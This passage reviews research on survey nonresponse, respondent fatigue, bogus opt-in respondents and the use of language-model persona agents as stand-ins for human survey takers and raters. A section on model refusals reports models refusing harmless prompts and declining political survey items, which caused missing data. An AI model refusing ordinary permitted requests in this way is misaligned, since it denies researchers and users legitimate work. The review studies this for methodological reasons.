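Published survey data often don't distinguish even the outward forms of nonresponse. In the results of a February 2026 survey on artificial intelligence, Pew Research Center (2026) uses a single "no answer" category for people who skipped a question on the web, refused to answer it by telephone or said by telephone that they didn't know. If a question offered "not sure" as an option, "no answer" covers only the skips and refusals. The questionnaire from Pew Research Center (2026) has separate codes for "don't know" and refusal on the telephone, but only one code for a blank answer on the web. Someone without an opinion can tell an interviewer so, but can only leave a web question blank if it has no such option.

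Breaking off, or quitting partway through, leaves every later question blank. Fewer than 1% of the panel members who logged on to this survey and answered at least one item broke off, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). A persona agent that answers each question in a separate call can't break off, and it can skip a question only if the researcher accepts a blank as a valid reply.

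### Opinions about laws that do not exist

Errors of commission are hard to detect because a baseless opinion looks like any other. Bishop, Oldendick and colleagues (1980), in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, got around this by asking people in the Cincinnati area whether the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which did not exist, should be repealed. About a third gave an opinion when the question didn't offer a way to decline. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

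In *Public Opinion and Public Ignorance*, Schuman and Presser (1980) asked people about real but obscure bills, including the Monetary Control Act of 1979. About 30% of people gave an opinion when the question had no "don't know" option, and about 10% when it had one. Schuman and Presser thought many of these people were guessing from the name what the bill would do (control inflation, for example) and giving their opinion of that, rather than simply choosing at random.

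People who give an opinion on the Public Affairs Act, which does not exist, are treating a strange question fairly sensibly. In *Optimizing Survey Questionnaire Design in Political Science*, Pasek and Krosnick (2010) recall the philosopher Paul Grice's point that listeners normally assume a speaker is being truthful and relevant. A respondent who assumes this will conclude that the act exists. Pasek and Krosnick also note that people tend to choose from the answers offered even when "other" would suit them better. The same tendency may explain why so many more people say "don't know" when it is listed.

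Researchers could run the same test on persona agents, but they would have to invent a new law. The Public Affairs Act is a standard example in writing about polls, so it probably appears in a model's training data, and the model may identify it as fictitious, which few of the original respondents did. If the agents answer as people do, a minority of them should give an opinion on the new law, and that share should fall sharply when the question offers a way to decline. The agents would be better informed than the public if they always recognized the law as fictitious, and more gullible if they always gave an opinion.

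### Who chooses "don't know"

Survey researchers disagree about whether to offer a "don't know" option in every question, though these results seem to favour it, and surveys are inconsistent about including one. Pasek and Krosnick show that in the American National Election Studies, the question on political ideology ends with "or haven't you thought much about this?", while a question on whether the country's position in the world has grown weaker or stronger has no such ending.

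The argument against offering a "don't know" option is that it tempts people who have an opinion to avoid the work of reporting it. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, examined this with nine experiments in three household surveys. People were more likely to choose the option if they were less educated, put little effort into answering, or answered secretly instead of aloud, and if the question came late in the survey.

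The finding about education fits both sides of the dispute, since less educated people may have fewer political opinions as well as less practice at working them out. The effect of a question's position is better evidence of satisficing, because people get tired during an interview but don't lose their opinions.

Krosnick and colleagues also found that answers were no more consistent over time when a question offered a "don't know" option than when it didn't. They should have been more consistent if the option mainly removed people who had no opinion. The extra answers gained by omitting the option were therefore about as good as the rest, at least on the topics in these surveys. This may not hold for a question about the Monetary Control Act, where most opinions had little basis. Whether a "don't know" option removes noise or loses information thus depends on how familiar the topic is.

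### What nonresponse does to a poll result

Suppose a poll asks 1,000 people to choose between two policies, and 300 of them have no view. The other 700 split 60/40, with 420 favouring policy A and 280 favouring policy B.

If the question offers "don't know", perhaps 200 of the 300 choose it and 100 guess, 50 for each policy. Policy A then gets 470 of the 800 substantive answers, or 58.75%. If the question has no such option and all 300 guess evenly, A gets 570 of 1,000, or 57%. Persona agents that always answer as the informed people do would give A 60%, with no "don't know" answers.

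An experiment of ordinary size would miss differences this small. With 1,000 people asked each version of the question, the 1.75-point difference between 58.75% and 57% has a standard error of about 2.3 points. This may be partly why Schuman and Presser, in their wider set of experiments, usually found that offering a "don't know" option did little to change how the remaining answers were divided.

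The effect can be much larger if people without a view don't guess evenly. Suppose policy B has the more attractive name, and 80% of those who guess pick it. Without a "don't know" option, A gets 420 + 60 = 480 votes out of 1,000, and B wins. With the option, A leads with 440 of 800 votes, or 55%. Agents that answer only as informed people do would not reproduce this reversal or the name-based guessing that causes it, so a team using them to test names for the policies would not learn that the name can decide the result.

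People with opinions may also choose "don't know", as Krosnick and colleagues feared. Suppose 100 of the 700 choose it in the first version, and 60 of them favour B. Policy A then gets 430 of 700 substantive answers, or 61.4%, which is more than its share among everyone with a view. So a "don't know" option can shift the result in either direction, depending on who chooses it.

### The middle option as a hidden "don't know"

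Some people without an opinion choose the middle of the scale. The designers of the American National Election Studies tried to prevent this with their "feeling thermometer", on which people rate politicians from 0 to 100. The instructions that Pasek and Krosnick quote define 50 as feeling neither particularly warm nor cold, and let respondents skip anyone whose name they don't recognise. Most scales that run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" have no such instruction, and someone who picks the middle option, "neither agree nor disagree", could easily have a neutral opinion or none at all.

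In *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) asked people who had chosen the middle option what they meant by it. The vast majority had no opinion. Sturgis and colleagues call such answers "face-saving don't knows", because saying "neither" is less embarrassing than admitting ignorance. Moving these people from the middle of the scale to "don't know" changed the average opinions and the relationships between opinions and other variables.

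Embarrassment explains this behaviour better than satisficing does. People who said they were interested in the topic were more likely to give a face-saving "don't know", although interest should make people more willing to think. Somebody who has just claimed to follow an issue would be more embarrassed to admit having no view on it. A stand-in would therefore need to reproduce this social motive, and making its persona less diligent would not be enough.

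### Whether "don't know" hides knowledge

On factual questions, the dispute is over whether people who say "don't know" could have given the right answer. The political scientist Jeffery Mondak has argued that tests of political knowledge partly measure willingness to guess. If two people each know four answers on a ten-question test with four options per question, the one who says "don't know" to the other six scores 4, while the one who guesses scores 5.5 on average. Mondak and Anderson (2004), in *The Knowledge Gap*, attributed about half of the measured difference in political knowledge between American men and women to women saying "don't know" more often.

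On the other side, Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008), in *An Experiment on the Measurement of Political Knowledge in Surveys*, asked people who had said "don't know" for their best guess. The guesses were little better than chance. Luskin and Bullock (2011) reached a similar conclusion in *"Don't Know" Means "Don't Know"*.

If a share k of the people who say "don't know" do know the answer, and the rest guess blindly among m options, then the share of correct guesses is

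c = k + (1 − k)/m.

With four options, a result of 30% correct gives k = (0.30 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 7%. Most of the correct answers would then be lucky guesses.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Even if people who answer "don't know" have no knowledge of the answer, people who guess will score higher than equally ignorant people who don't, so comparisons between groups that differ in their willingness to guess will be unfair. A persona agent that attempts every factual question does not reproduce this reluctance to guess, however often it answers correctly (a later section covers stand-ins that answer more questions correctly than the people they represent).

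### When models refuse

Language models have their own form of nonresponse. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and some models also avoid taking sides in politics. Early versions of this training were crude. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) showed that Meta's Llama 2 refused many harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) studied a popular political questionnaire and found that models often failed to choose an option unless the prompt forced them to. Most earlier research had used prompts that forced a choice. The forced choices also differed from the views the models expressed in free text.

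Missing answers were still a problem in 2026. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four experiments on how people's motives shape their political opinions. For example, some versions of the original material encouraged people to follow their party, and others to weigh the arguments fairly. Pate and colleagues gave this material to ten models and asked for a numerical answer. In the main experiment, they did not describe a person to the models. They dropped a model from the analysis of an experiment if it failed to give more than 10% of the expected answers in any condition.

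Pate and colleagues lost 18 of the 40 combinations of model and experiment to missing answers. Only OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and o3-mini and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave enough answers in all four experiments. Pate and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are the most prone to missing answers, because four of the five gave too few in at least two experiments. But three of the five other models did too, so the difference is small.

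Whether a model answered often depended on the information in the prompt. In the experiment on oil drilling and a bill for young immigrants, six models had a different rate of missing answers in the control condition than in the others. This is a serious problem because selective nonresponse can look like a change of opinion. Suppose a model, if it always answered, would support a policy in 50 of 100 calls, with or without a party's endorsement. If the endorsement leads it to refuse in 20 of the 50 calls in which it would have opposed the policy, recorded support rises from 50% to 62.5% (50 of 80).

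The 10% rule limits this distortion but doesn't remove it. On a scale from 1 to 7, leaving out a tenth of the answers could shift the average by up to 0.6 points, but only if all the missing answers were at one end of the scale and all the rest were at the other.

Pate and colleagues suspect that an internal mechanism prevents the models from responding, and suggest that stand-ins may be suitable only for less controversial topics. They did not establish the cause, however, and some of the missing answers may have occurred because models reached their output limit before answering. In preliminary tests, reasoning models often failed to answer when the limit was 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), so Pate and colleagues doubled it for those models.

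### Why a safety refusal is not human nonresponse

Models refuse some questions, as people do, but refusals learned in safety training depend mainly on the topic and wording of the request, whereas human nonresponse depends on what a person knows, thinks and is willing to say. A persona agent may refuse a question about abortion whether it is described as a lifelong campaigner or as someone who has never thought about the subject, though among people only the second is likely to have no answer.

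Models also tend to refuse the wrong questions. People often lack opinions about obscure matters, while safety training makes models cautious about contentious ones, on which most people have a view. Suppose that 40% of people say "don't know" to a question about a banking bill, and 2% to a question about abortion. A model that always answers the first question and refuses the second in 42% of calls has the same average nonresponse rate, 21%, but all its missing answers are on the question that people almost always answer.

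A model's safety refusal most closely resembles a person's unwillingness to answer. But people who won't say how they voted are usually protecting themselves, and whether they answer depends on who is asking and who might find out. A model's refusal doesn't protect the person described in the prompt. It can also disappear when the developer updates the model or the researcher rewrites the prompt, even though nothing about that person has changed. Researchers should therefore count refusals separately from "don't know" answers.

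### The neutral answers that models leave out

A stand-in that never refuses can still misrepresent people who have no opinion. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, gave three models profiles of 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey, including each person's sex, age, education, income, religion and party identification. The models had to predict each person's answers to two questions about vaccines. Although vaccines are a divisive subject in the United States, the final data had no missing predictions.

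When asked how far they agreed that vaccines are safe, 26% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini predicted this answer for nobody, Google's Gemini 3 Flash for 1% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 5%.

The models replaced the middle option with different answers. GPT-5.4-mini had all 340 respondents agreeing that vaccines are safe, when 70% actually did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 34% disagreeing, when only 4% did. Leaving out neutral answers would not fix the comparison, because about 95% of the real respondents who took a side thought vaccines were safe, compared with about 64% of those simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

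A general tendency to avoid the middle of a scale can't explain the gap, because the models predicted the middle option too often on the other question. That question asked about confidence in the federal government's oversight of the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. The models predicted the middle option, "only some confidence", for between 56% and 86% of people, while 38% chose it. This option expresses an opinion, whereas people often choose "neither agree nor disagree" because they don't have one. Huang and Lee therefore suggest that the models infer a position from every profile, even when the person may have none. They note that they arrived at this interpretation after seeing the results, and that the evidence for hidden "don't knows" comes mainly from issues that get little public attention. Vaccine safety got a lot of attention in 2022, so more of the neutral respondents may really have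 been neutral.

There is also a statistical explanation. Huang and Lee asked for a single answer each time, at a low temperature, and took the most common one over ten runs. Suppose a model gives each person a 36% chance of strongly agreeing, a 34% chance of agreeing and a 26% chance of choosing the neutral option. These are close to the real proportions, but a model that always reports the most likely answer will never report the neutral one. It will also report "only some confidence" far too often if it gives that answer the highest probability for most people. Huang and Lee repeated their main analyses with one randomly chosen run per person and got similar results. But two of the models gave nearly the same answers in every run, so for those models a single run was also close to the most likely answer. Asking the models for the probability of each answer would help separate the two explanations,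 and Huang and Lee say their conclusions don't extend to that method.

Whatever the cause, a high score for predicting individuals won't reveal the gap. Huang and Lee measured agreement between predicted and actual answers with weighted kappa, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the predictions are unrelated to the answers. It can be written as

κ = 1 − MSE / [Var(Y) + Var(P) + (Ȳ − P̄)²],

where Y stands for the actual answers, P for the predictions, and MSE for the mean squared difference between them. Spreading the predictions more widely increases Var(P), so κ can rise even if the errors get no smaller.

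This happened when Huang and Lee rewrote their casual prompts in the style of a formal survey record. On the question about federal oversight, the change raised κ for Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.046, averaged over different positions of party identification in the profile. But the model's mean squared error also rose slightly, and its predicted distribution moved further from the real one. For the other two models, the formal style improved the distribution. Choosing the prompt by κ alone would therefore have made the estimate of public opinion worse for one model and better for the others.

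Comparisons of this kind also tend to exclude the people most relevant to this test, those who don't answer every question. The sample included only respondents who gave a valid answer to all five questions in the survey's vaccine module, and Huang and Lee then removed another 31 people whose family income was missing. These steps are reasonable in a study of prompts, but they mean that the models never had to predict who would leave a question unanswered.

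Evidence from other opinion questions is similar. *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that surveys of digital twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. One chapter, *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Smith, 2026), found that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and portray some responses as nearly universal. When such a response is an opinion, it leaves almost no room for people who are unsure. Another chapter covers how synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge.

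Huang and Lee cite a comparison in which 16% of human answers to opinion questions that offered "not sure" were "not sure", but only 4% of synthetic answers were. A gap that large can change a poll's main finding. Suppose 50% of people support a policy, 34% oppose it and 16% are not sure. If a silicon sample reduces the last group to 4% and splits the other 12 points proportionally between support and opposition, support rises to 57%, and a policy backed by exactly half the public appears to have a clear majority.

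## Fatigue and careless answers in long surveys and rating tasks

Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues found that people say "don't know" more often to questions that come late in a survey. People may be tired by then, but the later questions could also be harder, since in most surveys they differ from the earlier ones. Researchers can rule out difficulty as the cause by randomising the order, so that the same question comes early for some people and late for others.

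### What an extra hour does to an answer

Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, randomized part of the question order in household surveys in rural Liberia and Malawi that took about two and a half hours. Everyone first answered the same sections on the household and its farm, which took over an hour. The three randomized blocks came next and covered savings, spending, health and other matters. People therefore reached a given section up to about half an hour earlier or later. Jeong and colleagues scaled these differences up to estimate the effect of reaching a section a full hour later.

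An extra hour reduced the number of things people listed in answer to most of the open questions by 26% to 64%. When the interviewer read out a list instead (did the household eat bananas last week?), the effect was smaller, at 10% to 19% on four of the nine lists, with no clear effect on the other five. Hearing a list may help tired people remember, but the two kinds of question also covered different topics, which could explain the difference.

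Reported spending on food fell by 25% for each extra hour of interviewing before the question, although what a household eats doesn't depend on when an interviewer asks about it. A respondent who forgets the bananas, or wants to avoid follow-up questions about them, says "no", and the household looks slightly poorer than it is. Researchers can't see this omission in the data, whereas a "don't know" would show them that something is missing.

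Fatigue can also distort the data on some groups more than others. *Are we done yet?* describes an experiment in rural Ghana in which one person was asked about the work of everyone in the household, with the order of the members randomised. Each place further down the list reduced the number of activities reported for that member by 2.2%. The losses were larger for women and young people, so a study of who works in these villages would have understated their share.

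Answers also change over the course of web surveys, even though these are shorter. Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, told people that a survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and randomized the order of its question blocks. People answered later questions faster, with shorter replies to open questions and more uniform ratings. According to Revilla and Hoehne (2020), these respondents also skipped more questions near the end. The announced length had an effect before anyone could get tired, since 75% of people started the 10-minute version and only 62% started the 30-minute one.

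But a longer survey doesn't always produce worse answers. In *Surely Shorter is Better?*, Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,000 Austrian households to a 35-minute or a 50-minute self-completed version of the European Social Survey. People skipped an average of 3.2 of the 121 shared questions in the short version and 3.4 in the long one. The final section of both versions included 21 items on personal values, and people varied their ratings about equally in each, although those with the long version had up to 92 more questions to answer. The margin of error allows for an increase in skipping of about a third, but any harm from the extra 15 minutes was probably modest.

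These results might differ because Jeong and colleagues measured fatigue only after people had been talking for more than an hour, with an interviewer waiting for each answer, whereas the Austrian respondents could put the questionnaire down and come back to it. IFPRI's *Does Survey Duration Affect Data Quality* (2026), a presentation from a food policy research institute, reports that moderate length improves the data, excessive length harms them, and no threshold holds for every survey. Researchers therefore have no standard rate of fatigue to build into a stand-in.

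### Careless people and fraudulent accounts

Careless responding means answering questions with little or no attention to their content. Fatigue is one cause, but some people answer this way from the start. Researchers look for people who finish too fast to have read the questions, who give long runs of the same answer, or who agree with both a statement and its opposite. They also plant trap questions, which have only one answer that an attentive and honest person could give. Each check misses some careless people. For example, someone who watches television while answering can be slow enough to pass the speed check, and someone who alternates between 3 and 4 produces no long runs.

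Some bad answers come from people who never tried to answer honestly. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, a Pew Research Center study, examined an online opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults from November 2024. People sign up to take opt-in surveys for small rewards. These rewards attract "bogus" respondents, who make no effort to answer truthfully and want only to collect the reward. Surveys that select people at random largely avoid bogus respondents because nobody can volunteer, though a few of the people selected will still be inattentive.

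Mercer used four trap questions. In response to two of them, 6% of respondents said they used a social media platform that does not exist, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. In all, 18% gave at least one such answer. A commercial screening service flagged 48% of the same respondents, and 12% wrote something irrelevant, nonsensical or apparently AI-generated in reply to an open question. The measured rate of careless or bogus answers therefore depends heavily on the check used. It also depends on the source of the sample. In an earlier Pew study, 8% of opt-in respondents said "yes" to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, many of them about rare characteristics, compared with 1% to 2% of people in randomly recruited panels.

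Bogus answers tend to be "yes" or an option near the top of a list, and they come disproportionately from people who claim to be young or Hispanic, probably often falsely. Many bogus respondents seem to say they voted for whoever won. Those who said "yes" to nearly everything favoured Donald Trump by 30 points in the 2024 survey and Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points in the earlier study, which asked about the 2020 election.

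Removing everyone who failed a trap question reduced the average response-order effect across 13 questions from 7 percentage points to 3. The people removed were less than a fifth of the sample but accounted for more than half of what looked like a human bias. A silicon sample with a 3-point order effect would seem too little affected by response order compared with the unscreened data, but would match the screened data on average.

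Screening can also make results less accurate. Before screening, Trump and Kamala Harris were tied at 48%, close to the true result. Removing the people who failed the trap questions put Harris 3 points ahead. Her supporters were apparently overrepresented among the genuine respondents, and the bogus Trump votes had offset this.

Another method kept only people whom Pew could match to a voter register, which raised the average order effect to 9 points. About half the sample declined to give a name and address, and these people were mostly genuine. Only 3% of them said "yes" to nearly everything, compared with 12% of those who gave their details.

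### Tired and careless raters

Carelessness among raters shows up as disagreement. Suppose that two attentive raters agree on 90% of yes/no items, and that each label now has a 10% chance of being a coin flip. Both labels are real with probability 0.9², or 81%, and then the raters agree 90% of the time. In the other 19% of cases at least one label is a coin flip, and they agree half the time. Agreement falls to

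0.81 × 0.9 + 0.19 × 0.5 = 82.4%.

Two attentive raters with somewhat different standards could also agree on 82.4% of items, so a team can't tell from this figure which kind of disagreement it has.

Carelessness may hardly affect agreement if the careless answer is also the usual one. Suppose two raters, when attentive, each call 20% of replies unsafe and agree on 90% of items. If each then marks "safe" without reading the reply 10% of the time, agreement falls only to 88.3%, but each rater reports 18% of replies as unsafe instead of 20%. A safety team would notice random answers sooner, although the automatic "safe" labels are the ones that hide harmful replies.

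Rating projects can run for weeks. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, mostly in seven batches of 500. They measured agreement with a kappa that corrects for chance,

κ = (A − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m),

where A is the share of pairs of labels that agree and m is the number of possible labels, here five. It fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last.

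If each label has a probability c of being a random pick among the m options, this kappa shrinks by a factor of (1 − c)². For random labelling to explain the whole decline, about 19% of the labels in the last batch would have to be random, assuming none in the first were. Two of the five options were "mixed" and "indeterminate", so random picks at that rate would have put about 8% of the last batch's labels in those two categories, but disagreements involving them stayed negligible throughout. Most disagreements were between "negative" and "neutral", which suggests that the students still read the tweets but distinguished those two labels less carefully, or by different standards.

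The usual warning signs were not much help. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but the largest speed-up came while agreement was still high. The average run of the same label grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as a sign of labelling on autopilot. However, if the tweets came in random order, a perfectly careful rater who used the three main labels in their final proportions would produce runs averaging about 1.6 labels, only slightly shorter than the later runs.

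The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues connect the longer gaps to coursework deadlines. The early batches also had the shortest gaps, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from that of progress through the project. Students who labelled the same tweet in the same minute may also have been sitting together and talking. The data show that quality fell, but with three raters and no random assignment, they don't establish why.

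Experiments with random assignment give better evidence about the cause. When Kern and colleagues split their labelling task into two passes, annotators used each label less often on the second pass than on the first. They suggest fatigue as a possible explanation, partly because models predicted the offensiveness labels from the second pass less well than those from the first. The hate labels did not show this difference in prediction.

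Question order also matters when people have little time to get tired. In two other layouts, people answered both questions about one tweet before moving on to the next. They marked 29.6% of tweets hateful when that question came first and 28.2% when it came second. The gap was wider, 46.6% against 39.3%, in an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022) that Kern and colleagues describe. Neither experiment showed a drop in offensive labels when that question came second. Someone who has just called a tweet offensive may feel less need to call it hateful too, which would be a judgement about the tweet rather than a lapse of attention.

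The layout affected the models trained on the labels as well. When Kern and colleagues trained classifiers on each set, the one that learned from the single-screen layout was the least accurate at detecting offensive language, at 77.2% compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. (This measure averages the accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets.)

### Which bad answers a stand-in should give

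Estimates of public opinion should exclude fraudulent accounts. If a developer tuned persona agents to match raw opt-in data, the agents would say "yes" to almost anything when simulating young or Hispanic adults, though much of that pattern probably comes from people who are neither. But a team that buys ratings on an online marketplace will encounter fraudulent accounts, and it could use imitations of them to test its filters.

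Inattentive people, by contrast, belong to the population, so a forecast of a survey's results has to include their mistakes. The 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues removed from the DICES panel could have been of either kind. A team needs stand-ins for them only if it wants to predict the panel's raw results rather than the cleaned ones.

The human data used as a benchmark need vetting too. Westwood (2025) showed in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* that AI-generated answers can now pass common quality checks. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a set of experiments on survey participants, reports that survey length had comparatively little effect on suspected AI use, although tired respondents might seem the most likely to use a chatbot.

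### Whether persona agents tire

The way researchers question most persona agents prevents them from showing fatigue. *QSTN* (2025), which describes software for giving questionnaires to models, distinguishes three methods: asking each question in a new context, asking the questions one after another in the same conversation, and putting them all in a single prompt. According to *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, the usual practice is to ask one question at a time and reset the model in between.

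With a reset, the model receives the persona description B and the question q, but nothing about what came before. The question's position k in the questionnaire therefore cannot affect the answer:

P(answer | B, q, k) = P(answer | B, q).

For the agent, answering the 300th question is the same task as answering the first, so it can't get bored or learn that "yes" brings follow-up questions. If its later answers are worse, it must be because the later questions are harder for it or because of chance.

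The other two methods leave room for position effects, but few studies have directly tested whether persona agents answer worse towards the end of a long questionnaire. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), which describes another tool for giving psychological questionnaires to models, leaves comparing separate prompts with a continuous conversation to further research because a fair comparison is hard to design. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that splitting their 68 statements into separate calls changed the scores. This shows that context affects the scores, but a test for fatigue would have to randomise the order of the statements within one long call and check whether answers get worse towards the end.

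The nearest evidence comes from conversations. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people with different levels of ADHD symptoms. The models' questionnaire answers about themselves stayed stable as the conversation went on, but observer ratings of the more severe personas declined, so the models were acting the part less strongly. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), by contrast, the simulated patients' questionnaire scores rose over nine neutral exchanges in four of the five models, making the patients look more ill.

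Neither change looks much like human fatigue, which makes answers shorter and more uniform. The models drifted from the person they were meant to simulate. A researcher who saw only that their answers changed over time could mistake this drift for fatigue.

The difference matters to a team that uses stand-ins to decide how many conversations to give each rater. Agents that start afresh for every item will do as well on a batch of 350 as on a batch of 50, so the team will see no loss of quality in the longer batch. If the agents drift instead, the team might shorten the batches for a reason unrelated to its raters.

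## Stand-ins that know too much

People also make mistakes when they are fresh and attentive, because they don't know the answer. A stand-in should make these mistakes too. But models train on far more text than anyone could read, and describing an uninformed person in the prompt doesn't remove what they learned from it.

### The melting point of aluminium

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai found this problem when they simulated a wisdom-of-crowds experiment in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2023). Such experiments test whether the median of many guesses is close to the truth even when most of the guesses aren't. It can be, because some people guess too high and others too low. They combined 500 surnames with three titles to make 1,500 simulated participants, and asked each one ten general-knowledge questions, five of which came from an earlier experiment with 52 people.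 In one prompt, for example, Ms. Huang couldn't look anything up and had been told to guess if she was unsure, and the model filled in her answer.

The table gives the median answers to the five older questions. Davinci is a version of GPT-3 without alignment training, in which developers adjust a model to follow instructions and be truthful. OpenAI released the other two models later.

| Question | Truth | People | davinci | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
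|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 | 136 | 206 | 206 |
| Melting point of aluminium (°C) | 660 | 240 | 435 | 660 | 660 |
| 100 °C in degrees Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 | 100 | 212 | 212 |
| Earth days in a year on Mars | 687 | 365 | 327 | 687 | 687 |
| Speed of sound in air (m/s) | 343 | 333 | 348 | 343 | 340 |

On all ten questions, text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 each gave the same answer for at least half of the simulated participants. That answer was exactly right, except where GPT-4 rounded the speeds of sound and light. The human participants disagreed much more. The middle half of their guesses for aluminium's melting point spanned 532 degrees, and their median guess was 420 degrees too low. A researcher with only the simulated answers would have concluded that people can find a melting point by pooling their guesses.

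Aher and colleagues called this a hyper-accuracy distortion and suspected that alignment training had caused it. Davinci's scattered answers fit that explanation but don't prove it, because OpenAI had not published the details of how these models differed, and davinci may instead have known less. Its median answer for the number of chromosomes in a dog was 16, while the correct answer is 78.

### Digital twins in new experiments

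The models had only these participants' names, so they had little basis for making one participant less knowledgeable than another. Digital twins are a fairer test. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Eighty-five of those questions tested cognitive ability, so the prompt included examples of what the person got right and wrong. They also instructed the model to account for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases". They then asked 1,784 of these people and their twins new questions in 19 preregistered sub-studies with 164 outcomes.

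Two sub-studies included questions with correct answers, one on the fees and surcharges that sellers add to prices and the other on how recommendation algorithms use a person's past behaviour. The twins tended to answer these questions perfectly. They were also more likely than the people to report choosing what they watch or read in order to influence later recommendations. In a sub-study of quantitative intuition, the twins picked the textbook answer much more often than the people did.

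Peng and colleagues call the wider pattern hyper-rationality. One sign of it is that the twins did not show the attraction effect, while the people in the sub-study did. In this effect, adding a third option that is clearly worse than one of two existing options tends to make that existing option more popular, although neither of the original two has changed. Peng and colleagues also count the twins' lack of a compromise effect, a preference for middle options, as evidence of hyper-rationality. But in their results the people had no compromise effect either, so the twins matched them on this point.

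The twins' responses to defaults are harder to describe as too rational. In a question about a green energy plan, people tended to stay with the preselected plan, but the twins did not. In a question about organ donation, the twins showed a strong default effect and people showed none. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had seen the famous organ-donation result in its training data.

The result was similar when they prompted participants to think about accuracy before deciding which entertainment headlines to share. The twins became better at favouring true headlines over false ones, as earlier research would predict, but the people showed no reliable change. So a twin that is too rational in a new experiment can still be too biased in a famous one. A team that validates its twins on classic experiments may see the expected biases and wrongly conclude that the twins err as people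 do.

Across all outcomes, the twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.197 with those of the people they represented, compared with 0.145 for agents that received only demographic details. A correlation of 0.197 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. It is low partly because people's earlier answers don't predict their new ones very well. Even a conventional statistical model that used the same profiles and learned from up to 650 people's actual answers to each new question stayed below a correlation of 0.29.

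The correlation was higher than average for cognitive outcomes, but the twins could still have made fewer mistakes than the people on those outcomes. If two people score 3 and 6 out of 10 on a test and their twins score 9 and 10, the twins' scores rank the people correctly even though the twins made almost none of their mistakes.

Peng and colleagues also found that twins most closely matched their human counterparts when those people had more education and higher incomes. Hyper-accuracy would produce this pattern, since a well-informed person has fewer gaps in knowledge for the twin to fail to reproduce. However, the measure also covered opinions, where other biases could have the same effect.

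### Exam questions

Suresh (2025), in *Two-Faced Social Agents*, wrote descriptions of 15 school students from low, middle and high socioeconomic backgrounds, with details such as their parents' jobs and how they had prepared for tests. Three models then played each student and answered 28 mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, under three sets of conditions ranging from ideal to time pressure with distractions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got every question right for every student under all conditions.

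Claude Sonnet 4.5 did make mistakes, but it made more of them when standing in for better-off students, who outperform poorer students on the real SAT. Its accuracy was 95% for students from low socioeconomic backgrounds and 91% for those from high ones. The first comparison was too small to be conclusive, but the reversal appeared again with 45 students and 54 questions. Suresh suggests that training against stereotypes may have overcorrected the model, though the experiment didn't test this.

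When asked about preferences, all three models gave answers that clearly differed with the students' backgrounds, including on attitudes to risk, choice of college and plans for spending a windfall. The descriptions therefore affected the models' answers about preferences but not their mathematics. A team that finds the expected group differences in its persona agents' attitudes still can't assume that the agents will differ on tasks with a correct answer.

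Newer models have the same problem. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) used answers that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 gave to reading questions. They asked six models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would, and told them that the student might not always be correct. The pupils got 69% of answers right in one half of the sample and 66% in the other. The models got between 95.6% and 98.5%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the most capable models tested, scored highest.

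The models' few mistakes also tended to fall on different questions from the pupils' mistakes. The correlation in question difficulty between the models and the pupils was only 0.24 to 0.33, compared with 0.90 between the two halves of the human sample. Random guessing matched the pupils better, at 0.41, probably because guesses usually fail on questions that require ticking every correct box and no others. The pupils also found these questions the hardest.

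### The missing link between education and error

Test designers describe how ability affects answers with item response theory. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates able people from less able ones. When θ equals b, the person is right half the time.

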